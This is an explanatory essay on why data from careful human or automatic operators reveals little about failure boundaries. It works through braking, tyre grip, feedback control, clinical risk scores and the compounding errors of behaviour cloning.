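# Why training data from careful operators tells models little about failure boundaries

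## What is a failure boundary, and what do careful operators leave unrecorded?

A failure boundary separates the situations in which a system can still avoid failure from those in which it no longer can. A car heading for a wall crosses this boundary some metres before the wall, when even full braking would not stop the car in time. Good drivers seldom go near that point. Competent pilots, surgeons and plant operators also keep away from their own failure boundaries, and much of their skill lies in doing so.

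This habit matters to machine learning because engineers train many systems on records of such people at work. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that they do this because an algorithm that learns by experiment makes bad decisions early on, which are harmless in a simulator but may seriously harm real patients or customers. The alternative is to learn from a log of the system's normal operation. If the operator was careful, meaning a person or controller competent enough to keep the system well away from failure, the log will contain plenty of ordinary operation and very little from near the boundary.

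### States, actions and coverage

The vocabulary for this problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A state is the situation at one moment. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a robot's sensor readings and a patient's vital signs as examples. An action is what the decision-maker does next, such as a motor command or a choice of treatment. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, whether it takes the form of a neural network or a driver's unwritten habits.

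The behaviour policy is the rule, human or automatic, that chose the actions in a dataset. Engineers train another policy on the dataset, and this learned policy will usually differ from the behaviour policy in some states. Coverage is the extent to which the dataset contains the states the learned policy will meet and the actions it will choose.

Theorists put a number on coverage. For each pair of a state s and an action a, they divide the share of time that the learned policy π spends there by the share of the data that comes from there. The largest of these ratios is the concentrability coefficient, which *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) defines as the smallest constant C satisfying

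d(s,a) / μ(s,a) ≤ C for every s and a,

where d describes the learned policy's visits and μ the data. Suppose a learned policy spends 1% of its time braking hard at short range, and the data devote 0.01% to that situation. The coefficient is then at least 100, and the learner needs correspondingly more data. If the data contain no such moments at all, the coefficient is infinite. In that case, Steier notes, no method can dependably improve the policy without further assumptions.

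Coverage therefore depends on the policy as well as on the data. A large archive of good driving covers a policy that drives exactly as the recorded drivers did. It provides poor coverage for a policy that sometimes ends up too close and too fast, and more trips of the same kind would not help. In some one-step decision problems, according to Jiang and Xie, engineers make a few of the running system's choices random so that the log will cover the alternatives. Engineers can't safely do this with a car's brakes in traffic.

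### The failure set and the states around it

Control theorists classify a system's states by whether failure has happened and whether it can still be avoided. The failure set contains the states in which failure has already happened, such as a car in contact with an obstacle. In an unrecoverable state, failure has not happened yet, but no available action can prevent it. In all other states, here called ordinary states, at least one course of action keeps the system out of the failure set. The failure boundary runs between the ordinary states and the unrecoverable ones, so a system crosses the boundary before it fails. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall. The vehicle has not hit the wall yet, but it can no longer avoid the collision.

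Researchers in different fields have different names for these states. *Inevitable collision states* introduced that term to robotics. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call them "safe-but-infeasible" in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*. Control theorists usually group the unrecoverable states with the failure set and call the combined set the "backward reachable tube". In *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026), the tube contains every state from which the system will enter the failure set within a given time, regardless of the controls, under the worst disturbance the model allows.

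Xue and colleagues describe robot trials in which someone halts the machine whenever it nears a collision. The last recorded state shows no collision, so an algorithm that checks only for collisions will treat it as safe, even though inertia would have carried the robot into the obstacle a moment later if no one had intervened.

The boundary can also move while the obstacles stay fixed. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car driving through a forest. The trees fix the failure set, but the unrecoverable states also depend on how the car moves, so they change with the vehicle or road surface. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021 for automated driving, draws a similar boundary. It comes with models of a human driver, used to sort motorway scenarios into preventable ones, where the system must avoid the accident,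 and unpreventable ones, where it can only reduce the severity. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes how these models reproduce a driver's reaction to an emergency. The regulation's boundary therefore also depends on the assumed driver.

### A car that has to stop

For example, a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) straight towards a stationary obstacle. If we ignore reaction time and swerving, the state is the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle, and the action is how hard it brakes.

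Suppose the road allows braking of at most 8 m/s². A car braking at a constant rate a from speed v takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/(2a) metres. At 15 m/s that is 225/16, or about 14 m, so the failure boundary lies about 14 m before the obstacle. The distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 30 m/s the boundary is about 56 m from the obstacle.

Careful drivers traveling at 15 m/s start braking 40 m from the obstacle. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of 15²/(2 × 40), or about 2.8 m/s². A thousand logs of such stops would fit a grip limit of 8, 4 or 3 m/s² equally well, because any road that allows braking at 2.8 m/s² would have produced the same logs.

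A van now pulls out and stops 20 m ahead, and the car brakes as hard as the road allows. If the limit is 8 m/s², the car stops with 6 m to spare. At 4 m/s² it would need 28 m to stop. Braking over the 20 m available reduces the square of its speed from 225 to 225 − 2 × 4 × 20 = 65, so it hits the van at about 8 m/s. Nobody could tell from the logs which of these outcomes to expect.

| Grip limit | Distance needed to stop from 15 m/s | Careful stop from 40 m | Full braking from 20 m |
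|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 14 m | Stops, braking at 2.8 m/s² | Stops with 6 m to spare |
| 4 m/s² | 28 m | Stops, braking at 2.8 m/s² | Hits at about 8 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 37.5 m | Stops, braking at 2.8 m/s² | Hits at about 10 m/s |

Traffic researchers often measure danger by time to collision, the seconds until two road users would meet if both kept their present motion. Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, proposed it as a scale for detecting near misses. At 15 m/s, a car 40 m from the obstacle has 2.7 seconds and a car 20 m away has 1.3. The failure boundary on this scale is v/(2a), or 0.9 seconds on the road with a braking limit of 8 m/s² and 1.9 seconds on the road with a limit of 4 m/s². The car 20 m away can therefore still stop on the first road but not on the second. Time to collision measures how close a car is to the obstacle, but you also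 need to know the grip to work out how close it is to the failure boundary.

A near-failure state is a state close to the failure boundary, on either side of it. A near miss is an episode that came close to failure and ended safely. Near misses provide some of the evidence that careful driving leaves out. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, defines a near-crash by a rapid evasive manoeuvre that "approaches the limits of the vehicle capabilities". One emergency stop at 7 m/s² among the thousand logs would show that the road allows braking at least that hard, and the car 20 m from the van needs only 5.6 m/s² to stop in time.

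Such episodes are scarce even among drivers not selected for skill. Hankey, Perez and McClafferty (2016), in *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, searched 5,512,900 trip files from a US study that had fitted cameras and sensors to the cars of about 3,400 participants. They found 2,705 near-crashes, roughly one for every 2,000 files, and 1,549 crashes, including tyres clipping a kerb. One of their search rules flagged braking of 0.65 g or more (about 6.4 m/s²), which is more than twice what the careful driver in the example uses. The few near-crashes do seem informative. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, 2026) rated 2,000 of them by severity and concluded that those of moderate and high severity can inform models of crash risk.

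### Grip on real tyres

Engineers who estimate tyre grip face much the same difficulty as in the stylised braking example. Ojala (2026) writes in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* that sensors can generally reveal the available friction only at the limits of grip. Ojala compared several estimators of the friction coefficient, which is roughly the hardest possible braking divided by gravity, on one simulated drive. All estimates were confined to between 0.1 and 1. Standard estimators that updated continuously were off by 0.26 to 0.29 on average, while versions that ignored the tyres whenever they were barely slipping were off by 0.10 to 0.14. Ignoring the gentle driving helped because noise in those stretches had made the estimates drift. Ojala's own method, which draws its friction values only from moments of high slip, was off by 0.05.

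Ojala had to make the simulated car drive aggressively to get these results, and expects worse ones from natural driving, where tyres seldom reach their peak force.

How much a log of careful driving reveals about grip depends partly on the sensors. A tyre slips a little even under light braking, and the ratio of force to slip varies with the road surface, so some researchers have tried to infer grip from that ratio. Ojala reports that the ratio is noisy and does not always follow the friction coefficient. Still, a log that includes wheel slip may contain weak evidence about grip that a log of speeds and distances lacks.

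### Three kinds of missing knowledge

A model trained on careful operation may lack information about where the failure boundary is, what happens beyond it, or how to act near it. These gaps can occur separately, and they have different remedies.

In the braking example, location means whether the boundary lies 14 m or 28 m from the obstacle. What happens beyond it includes the speed of the impact, the damage, and how the car moves once its tyres slide. In *Bayesian Optimization-based Tire Parameter and Uncertainty Estimation for Real-World Data*, Goblirsch, Ruhland and colleagues (2025) report an experiment that separates the two. They generated noisy data from a known tyre curve, in which force rises with slip to a peak and the tyre then begins to slide. They then fitted the curve again using only data below a chosen level of slip. With data up to 2% slip, the fitted curve badly overshot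 the peak. With data up to 8%, it matched the peak but went wrong in the sliding region. Only data up to 75% recovered the whole curve. Each fit used the same number of points, so the difference came from the range of slip the data covered.

Goblirsch and colleagues then fitted the same model to recordings from an autonomous race car. The car was driven hard enough to reveal the peak, but neither axle reached the pure sliding beyond it, so they recommended taking the parameter that governs that region from the literature or a test bench.

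Knowing where the boundary lies is different from knowing how to act. On the road with a limit of 8 m/s², the car 20 m from the van can stop if it brakes at 5.6 m/s² or more, but the logs contain no braking above 2.8 m/s². A policy that copied the recorded braking would hit the van at more than 10 m/s. Even an accurate estimate of the grip would not prevent the crash unless something also made the policy brake harder. A car can also brake correctly without knowing where the boundary lies, because braking as hard as the road allows is the right rule on both roads. The boundary's location matters more for earlier decisions, such as how fast to approach a blind bend.

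### The claim, and what it leaves open

The claim to test is that if the operator stayed well away from the failure boundary while recording a dataset, several different accounts of what happens near the boundary will fit the dataset equally well, and no method of training on that dataset alone can determine which is true. In the example, the accounts are the different grip limits above 2.8 m/s².

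This is a claim about evidence, so it does not predict that every model trained on careful driving will crash. A model may guess right or follow a rule that works on either road. The claim may also be too strong. Drivers presumably have reasons for braking at 40 m rather than 20, so their margins might be a clue to the danger. However, Qadri and colleagues proved that safe demonstrations alone cannot separate the failure set from the unrecoverable states around it.

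The claim also allows for knowledge from other sources, most obviously physics. Goblirsch and colleagues cite a recommended range of 0.7 to 1.3 for peak tyre grip on dry roads, which corresponds to braking of roughly 7 to 13 m/s². Anyone who knows that range and knows the road is dry can work out that the car will stop short of the van. That conclusion comes from earlier work with tyres, not from the thousand logs, and it would be wrong on an icy road.

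Written rules can help too. Xue and colleagues gave a language model a plain description of a safety constraint and had it write a function that marks unsafe states. They combined this function with a model of the robot's motion, learned from data with few or no violations, and simulated the missing violations. In simulated robot tasks, the policies trained this way broke the constraint less often. The written description specified which states count as failures but not how the robot moves near them. The method still relied for that on a model fitted mostly or wholly to safe records, and Xue and colleagues concede that the exact accuracy their first guarantee requires is rare in practice. Broad pretraining may fill part of the gap in a similar way, since a model trained on accident reports and footage of skids has evidence about failure that no careful driver recorded.

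## How does skilled control remove evidence about danger?

The most obvious way a skilled operator keeps danger out of the record is by avoiding it. The operator may also step in just before a failure, correct disturbances so quickly that the record never shows how the system behaves on its own, or give the riskiest cases so much attention that they turn out well. Several of these mechanisms can affect one dataset, and distinguishing them matters because a larger dataset fixes only some of them.

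### Avoidance

Suppose an operator holds a chemical reactor between 150 and 160 °C for ten years. Above some higher temperature, the reaction gives off heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, and the reactor runs away. As with the grip limit in the braking logs, no one can tell from the records whether that temperature is 175 °C or 220 °C, and another decade of the same operation would not settle it.

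Operators sometimes lapse, and their lapses are informative. If the reactor reaches 170 °C once every two years, a ten-year log contains five cases, and the logs of twenty similar reactors contain a hundred. But lapses seldom happen at random. If most of them occur while a coolant pump is failing, the hundred cases mostly show how a reactor with a failing pump behaves at 170 °C, and a reactor with a working pump may behave differently.

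A fitted model will usually return a number even for a region with no data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an example from a dataset of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model produces a separate risk curve for each measurement, and the curve for heart rate was nearly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The dataset contained no recorded heart rates in that range, apparently because its compilers had entered every normal rate as zero. This gap covered healthy values and came from a coding habit rather than caution, but the curve could still easily have been mistaken for a finding about patients, and a less transparent model would have hidden the problem.

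Control engineers have long known that too much caution prevents a controller from learning about the system it controls. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the idea to Feldbaum, who argued in 1960 that the best controller for an uncertain system has to probe the system to learn about it, but also act cautiously to keep it stable, since too much probing gives poor control. People who run plants or treat patients have good reason to favour caution.

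### Rescue

Sometimes the system enters a dangerous state and someone gets it out. The log then contains the dangerous state but pairs it with a good outcome, as in robot trials where a supervisor halts the machine just before a collision.

*Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (Dyagilev and Saria, 2015) describes how treatment can hide danger in hospital records. If clinicians always treat a certain group of very sick patients in time to prevent a bad outcome, a risk score trained on whether patients later had that outcome rates the group's symptoms as low-risk.

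Dyagilev and Saria measured the effect on an invented disease. Temperature tends to climb through ten levels in half of the simulated patients, and white blood cell count does the same in the other half. A patient who reaches level 10 dies. At levels 6 to 9, clinicians may give a treatment that returns the patient to a benign level. If the chance of treatment is 30% at each step, at most 0.7⁴, or about 24%, of the patients who reach level 6 get to level 10 without being treated first.

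A logistic regression model was trained on 1,000 patients to predict death within ten steps, then tested on 1,000 others. The table gives its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient who died higher than one who survived. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Treatment in the training data (chance per step) | Treatment in the test data | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, linear ranking score |
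|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.974 | 0.973 |
| High temperature, 10% | High temperature, 10% | 0.978 | 0.990 |
| High temperature, 10% | None | 0.963 | 0.974 |
| High temperature, 30% | None | 0.769 | 0.973 |
| High temperature, 30% | High white cell count, 30% | 0.510 | 0.978 |

The regression did well when clinicians treated the test patients as they had treated the training patients. It was almost useless in the last row, where clinicians left high temperatures alone and treated high white cell counts. In the training data, treatment had prevented many of the deaths from high temperature, so high temperature looked fairly harmless. When clinicians changed what they treated, the deaths shifted to patients the score had rated as safer.

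The last column shows Dyagilev and Saria's method, which learns from pairs of patient states labelled by which is worse. It continued to perform well throughout, but in this simulation a rule supplied the correct order for each pair. The method therefore learned about severity from a source other than the outcomes, much as it would if an experienced clinician labelled the pairs.

More patients from the same hospital would give a better estimate of the death rate under that hospital's treatment. To estimate the risk without treatment, an analyst also needs to know who received treatment and when, and needs some similar patients who went untreated. The simulation includes such patients because a severe patient goes untreated at 70% of steps, but a hospital that treats every severe patient immediately has none.

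When an operator takes over to prevent a crash, engineers can sometimes simulate what would have happened otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers more than 6.1 million miles driven by the company's automated cars, some with a trained operator on board. It counts every actual contact with another road user or object, as well as contacts that a simulation predicts would have happened if the operator had not taken over. This recovers some of the missing evidence, but the result depends on how the simulated road users behave after the takeover.

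### Cancellation by feedback

A good controller can also hide how the system behaves on its own. Let y(k) be how far some quantity has strayed from its target at step k, and let u(k) be the controller's correction. The system follows

y(k+1) = a·y(k) + b·u(k) + noise,

where a says how a deviation grows or shrinks if nobody acts, and b says how strongly the correction works. The noise is random, with a standard deviation of 1. The true values are a = 1.2 and b = 1, so an uncorrected deviation grows by 20% at every step. The controller applies u(k) = −0.9·y(k). Substituting this into the equation gives

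y(k+1) = (a − 0.9b)·y(k) + noise = 0.3·y(k) + noise.

Deviations now shrink by 70% a step. The log shows a calm system that returns quickly to its target.

From this log, an engineer can estimate only the combination a − 0.9b, not a and b separately. The values a = 0.75 and b = 0.5 also give 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.3, as does every other pair on the line a = 0.3 + 0.9b. Increasing the data from 10,000 steps to a million reduces the standard error on the combination from about 0.01 to about 0.001, but it doesn't show where on the line the true pair lies.

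The two pairs lead to opposite predictions about what happens without the controller. After 20 steps, a deviation of 1 grows to 1.2²⁰, or about 38, under the true values but shrinks to 0.75²⁰, or about 0.003, under the false ones. The predictions also differ for other controllers. In the table below, the gain is the number that multiplies −y in the controller's rule, and a deviation grows whenever the factor has an absolute value greater than 1.

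| Gain | Factor under the true values | Factor under the false values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (the controller in the log) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 (no control) | 1.2, grows | 0.75, shrinks |
| 1.5 | −0.3, shrinks | 0, vanishes at once |
| 3 | −1.8, grows | −0.75, shrinks |

The true system is stable for gains between 0.2 and 2.2. An engineer using the false values would expect any gain between −0.5 and 3.5 to be safe. The false model predicts the logged behaviour perfectly, so the log leaves both the upper and lower stability limits uncertain. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) argues more generally that a model identified from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers.

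Human operators do not follow an exact formula, and their irregularities can help to separate a from b, but they can also mislead. Suppose the operator sees each disturbance coming, as a driver might see a gust bend the trees, and cancels it in advance. The correction becomes −0.9·y minus the disturbance, and the noise disappears from the equation. In the log, the corrections then vary all the time while y stays near zero. If the log omits the disturbances, the best fit is b = 0, which would mean that the controls have no effect, and a longer log would only make that conclusion look more certain.

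### Persistent excitation and bursting

The usual remedy is to make the inputs vary enough to identify the system, a condition that control engineers call persistent excitation. Let φ(k) be the list of quantities that the unknown coefficients multiply, here y(k) and u(k). In the form that Annaswamy and Fradkov give, the data are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a number α > 0 such that, over every window of T steps,

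Σ φ(k)φ(k)ᵀ ≥ αI,

where I is the identity matrix. In words, the data must keep varying by some minimum amount in every direction, including every combination of y and u. The regulator's log fails this test because u is always −0.9 times y. Plotted against each other, the two form a straight line, and the combination 0.9y + u never moves from zero.

The variation can be small. Suppose the engineer adds a random +0.1 or −0.1 to each correction. The equation becomes y(k+1) = 0.3·y(k) + b·d(k) + noise, where d is the added signal, so the engineer can estimate b directly from the response to d. After 10,000 steps the standard error on b is about 0.1, small enough to tell 1 from 0.5. The added signal raises the variance of y by only 1%. In this system, an engineer can learn how badly things would go without control while keeping the deviation from getting much larger than usual.

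Ordinary operation sometimes provides enough information to identify the system. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (Hu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2025) proves that a common class of linear systems needs no added signal if the controller is complex enough, or the loop has enough delay, relative to the system. The regulator illustrates why delay helps. If the controller reacts one step late, with u(k) = −0.9·y(k−1), the true system follows y(k+1) = 1.2·y(k) − 0.9·y(k−1) + noise. The two coefficients can now be estimated separately from the log, and they give a and b. However, control is much worse, with the variance of y about eight times what it was without the delay.

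Where ordinary data fall short, Hu and colleagues prove that a sufficiently varied probing signal will make them informative. Their method chooses each probe to reduce the error in the estimates while keeping the disturbance to the output within limits that the user sets. If at some step no probe would satisfy the limits, it adds nothing and waits for the disturbance to die down. The method needs a stable controller that the engineer already knows, which rules out most human operators. (Some researchers add noise to human demonstrations for a related purpose.)

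Adaptive controllers show what can happen without excitation. They estimate the system while running it and set their own gain from the estimates. Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that such a controller can track its target well without ever finding the true values, so good performance doesn't show that its model is accurate. They use the same equation as above to explain a failure called bursting. When the output sits at a constant target, the data fix only one combination of the estimates, and small disturbances can make the rest drift, along with the gain. This has little effect until the factor gets close to −1, which in the example means a gain close to 2.2. As the controller reaches this boundary, the output starts to swing from side to side, and the swings provide data varied enough to correct the estimates. The output then settles, and the drift can begin again.

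Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* gives a simple case in which the output looks perfect. A constant push of 0.9 acts on the process, but the designer's model omits it. The controller settles on an estimate of 2.4 for a coefficient whose true value is 1.5. The two errors cancel, so the output sits exactly on its target of 1. But the factor that governs small deviations is 1.5 − 2.4 = −0.9, which is close to the stability limit of −1, and the output alone gives no sign of this.

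*Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) showed that several widely used identification algorithms can burst. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) proved a stronger result for a broad class of them: without conditions on the inputs, arbitrarily small disturbances can cause bursts. The worst possible burst does not vanish as the disturbances shrink to zero, because its size depends on the range of coefficients the designer thought possible and on the size of the input signals. Tsakalis also considers systems that change slowly, such as machines that wear. During a quiet period, the true coefficients can move without affecting the error that the estimator uses, so the estimator cannot detect the change until conditions shift and the error jumps.

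Sensor noise can cause bursts, as can lack of excitation. Åström shows that noise can do this by making the controller's coefficients fluctuate at random.

### Confounding by care

In the mid-1990s, a large US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Home treatment is cheaper, and it is safer for low-risk patients because hospitals expose them to other infections. One method produced readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of dying for patients with a history of asthma.

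Caruana and colleagues explain that the pattern was real. Doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. The records of their survival were complete and correctly labelled. The error came from comparing these patients with people who had received less care.

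A hypothetical hospital sends its asthmatic patients to intensive care, where 5% of them die. If they were sent home, 20% would die. Among other patients, 10% die under their usual care. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts a 5% risk of death for asthmatics. The hospital can use this prediction to forecast next year's deaths, as long as it keeps sending asthmatics to intensive care. If it instead uses the model to decide whom to send home, asthmatics will be among the first to go because their predicted risk is low, and their death rate will rise to 20%.

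The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided against using them on patients. They assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients. But they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could see that weight and change it.

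Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer and more accurate model to one of the original datasets and found the asthma pattern again. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. Because the model has a separate term for each condition, a doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The records don't show how far to raise it, so the doctor has to rely on medical knowledge or data from asthmatic patients who received ordinary care. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to vary patients' care just to collect better data.

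Another approach is to show clinicians what care a prediction assumes. *Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions* (Loreaux, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on intensive-care records to predict death and 13 treatments together. Two of the patients were men in their early eighties who were recovering from heart bypass surgery and had predicted risks in the lowest tenth. The model predicted mainly diuretics for one man but gave much higher chances of a transfusion, extra fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure for the other, who later needed a transfusion and blood-pressure drugs. A clinician who saw only the risk scores might have thought that both men needed less attention. Seeing the predicted treatments would give the clinician a reason not to reduce care, but it would not show what would happen to either man without those treatments.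 Loreaux and colleagues had not yet tested whether the extra information helps clinicians.

### What more data can cure

"More data" can mean more hours of the same operation or more variety in how people operate. The table separates the two.

| Mechanism | More of the same operation | Variety that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Helps only as fast as lapses accumulate | Visits to states nearer the boundary, real or simulated |
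| Rescue | Helps if the log records each intervention and similar cases sometimes go without one | Later or fewer interventions, or simulated endings |
| Cancellation by feedback | No help if the controller follows one fixed, simple rule | A small probing signal or a different controller |
| Confounding by care | No help if every high-risk case gets the extra care | Comparable cases under different care |

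Operators can differ in how they control a system while being equally careful. Suppose a second operator runs the regulator with a gain of 1.5. That log gives a − 1.5b = −0.3, and the first gives a − 0.9b = 0.3. Subtracting the second operator's equation from the first's gives 0.6b = 0.6, so b = 1 and a = 1.2. Both operators shrink deviations by 70% a step, so neither takes more risk than the other, yet their logs together show that the system is unstable without control.

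The same method would not find the reactor's runaway temperature if both operators stayed below 160 °C. The regulator's equation is linear for deviations of any size, so small deviations are enough to predict large ones. But many real systems behave differently near the boundary, as a tyre does when it begins to slide, so even very accurate coefficients from normal operation may be wrong there.

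## Why do policies that imitate experts fail after small errors?

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to train a policy on a careful operator's log. The model learns, by supervised learning, to output the action the operator took in each recorded state. A driving policy, for example, might take camera frames as input and output steering angles.

A policy's action changes the next state, whereas an image classifier's answer has no effect on the next picture. If a cloned driving policy drifts 30 cm to the left, the next frame shows a car 30 cm off-centre, and a careful driver's log contains few such frames. The policy's output there is partly a guess, and a poor guess moves the car further off-centre, where the log contains even fewer examples. A small error can therefore carry the policy towards the failure boundary through states for which it has no demonstrations.

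### How errors add up

Suppose a task lasts H steps, and each wrong step adds 1 to the loss. In the states the expert visits, the cloned policy chooses the wrong action with probability ε. In the worst case, the policy never returns to those states after its first mistake, so every later step is wrong.

The chance that the first mistake falls on any particular step is at most ε. A first mistake at step t spoils that step and all the later ones, which is H − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives an expected cost of at most

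ε·H + ε·(H − 1) + … + ε·1 = εH(H + 1)/2.

The loss grows with the square of H, so doubling the length of a task roughly quadruples the loss. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the looser bound εH² and cites problems in which the loss does grow quadratically. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, εH² is 10, and the sum above is about 5 because roughly one run in ten contains a mistake, which on average spoils about half of that run.

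Suppose the learner has also trained on the states it reaches by itself, and its error rate there is ε. Let r be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If we start with the expert in control for the whole task and hand the steps over to the learner one at a time, each handover adds at most rε to the expected cost, so H handovers add at most rεH. If the expert can undo any mistake at once, r is 1 and the bound is εH, or 0.1 in the example.

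However, Ross and colleagues point out that r can be as large as H in the worst case, which makes the bound no better than before. This can happen when a single wrong action takes the system across the failure boundary. Training on the learner's own states helps most when the system can still recover from an error.

### Errors that grow exponentially

The derivation counts each action as right or wrong. That suits button presses, but a learned steering angle is almost never exactly right, so the outcome depends on whether the resulting deviations shrink or grow.

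In the regulator from the previous section, an uncorrected deviation grows by 20% a step. If the expert starts exactly on target and stays there, the log contains only zero deviations and zero corrections. A policy that always outputs zero fits this log perfectly. But if something pushes the system off target by one millionth under this policy, the deviation reaches about 83 after 100 steps.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that exponential growth in error is unavoidable in the worst case. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) builds on this result and examines which changes to the policy or the data would prevent that growth.

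The assumptions are favourable to the learner. It observes the full state, the system contains no randomness, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. The expert's rule and the system's response are both smooth. The expert is also robust, in the sense that two runs under its control converge even if they start apart or receive different disturbances. Formally, there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that

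‖x(t) − x′(t)‖ ≤ C·ρ^(t−1)·‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + C·Σ ρ^(t−1−k)·‖w(k) − w′(k)‖,

where x and x′ are the states in the two runs, w and w′ are disturbances added to the expert's actions, and the sum covers the steps k before t. The influence of any past difference fades by the factor ρ at each step. The learner receives a number of expert runs but doesn't know the system's equations.

Even under these assumptions, if the system may be unstable without control, there are problems on which every algorithm's error in use exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with H. Larger networks, different training objectives, and offline reinforcement learning do not help. If the system is stable on its own, the same holds for any algorithm that produces a simple policy, meaning a smooth one that chooses each action from the current state with at most a fixed amount of randomness.

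The proof for stable systems uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other, and the log contains too little information for the learner to tell which system produced it. The learner could keep either system stable by doing nothing, but then it would not be imitating the expert. If it imitates the expert, it destabilises one of the two systems.

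These theorems show that hard cases exist, not that they are typical. A learner that knows the system's equations can avoid the problem, and Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning works if the expert's runs are spread widely enough around their usual path. A careful operator's runs tend not to be spread that widely. The concentrability coefficient does not reflect this lack of spread, because it equals 1, its best possible value, for the expert's own policy.

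### Committing to several actions at once

Many robot-learning systems use action chunking, in which the policy outputs a sequence of actions and the robot carries out several of them before the policy receives a new observation. Zhang and colleagues prove that this prevents errors from compounding if the system is stable on its own and the chunks are long enough. The policy's error when deployed is then at most a constant multiple of its error on the expert's data, however long the task.

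Suppose a deviation shrinks by 10% a step if left alone, but the policy has learned to push the wrong way, adding 15% of the deviation it observes. With a new observation at every step, the deviation grows by 5% a step and reaches 1.48 times its original size after eight steps. Now suppose the policy plans eight actions from one observation, and its internal model wrongly predicts that the deviation will shrink by 35% a step. The planned pushes shrink too, and the real deviation falls to 0.67 times its original size after eight steps. The policy still pushes the wrong way, but it no longer reacts to its own errors at every step.

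Chunking makes matters worse in a system where deviations grow by 20% a step, because eight steps without feedback multiply a deviation by 4.3. It doesn't supply the missing recoveries for driving either, because a car pointing slightly off its lane will not straighten by itself.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on an artificial stable system, using 100 expert runs of 64 steps each. They trained policies that output chunks of 1 to 16 actions, and all had a training error of at most 10⁻⁶. Errors still compounded exponentially when feedback was frequent, but longer chunks reduced the growth. In a similar simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, doing nothing eventually worked better than any learned policy.

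In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, policies trained on 100 demonstrations succeeded far more often when the arm executed slightly longer chunks of predicted actions. Predicting a long sequence but executing only its first action helped much less. Very long chunks reduced success again, because a 32-action chunk leaves the arm moving without feedback for about a second and a half. A low-level controller stabilized the system by holding the arm to its commanded positions. Chunking severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that had no such controller.

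### Shifted images and expert corrections

Long before these proofs, engineers knew that expert demonstrations lack examples of recovering from errors. Around 1990, ALVINN, a neural network with five hidden units, learned to steer a converted Chevrolet van by imitating a human driver for about five minutes. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau noted that a person who drives down the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back to the middle after drifting away.

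To fix this, Pomerleau made 14 extra images from each camera frame by shifting and rotating it, as if the van were up to 1.25 m to one side and pointing up to 6 degrees off course. For each image, a simple steering model calculated how to steer back to the point the driver had been heading for. A version in Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) used only sideways shifts, seven in each direction in steps of 0.25 m. The trained networks drove at up to 20 mph, the van's top speed.

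The shifted images cover cases where the van is off-centre but still easy to steer back. They leave out skids, excessive speed and anything else that shifting an image cannot reproduce. They also keep the peculiarities of the original road. On one dirt road with a ditch on the right, the network learned to steer by the ditch, and it swerved from side to side when the van drove back the other way.

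DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced, gets recovery examples from the expert instead of calculating them. It trains a policy on the expert's runs, then runs that policy and records the states the policy reaches. The expert specifies what to do in each of those states. DAgger adds these answers to the dataset, trains a new policy, and repeats the process.

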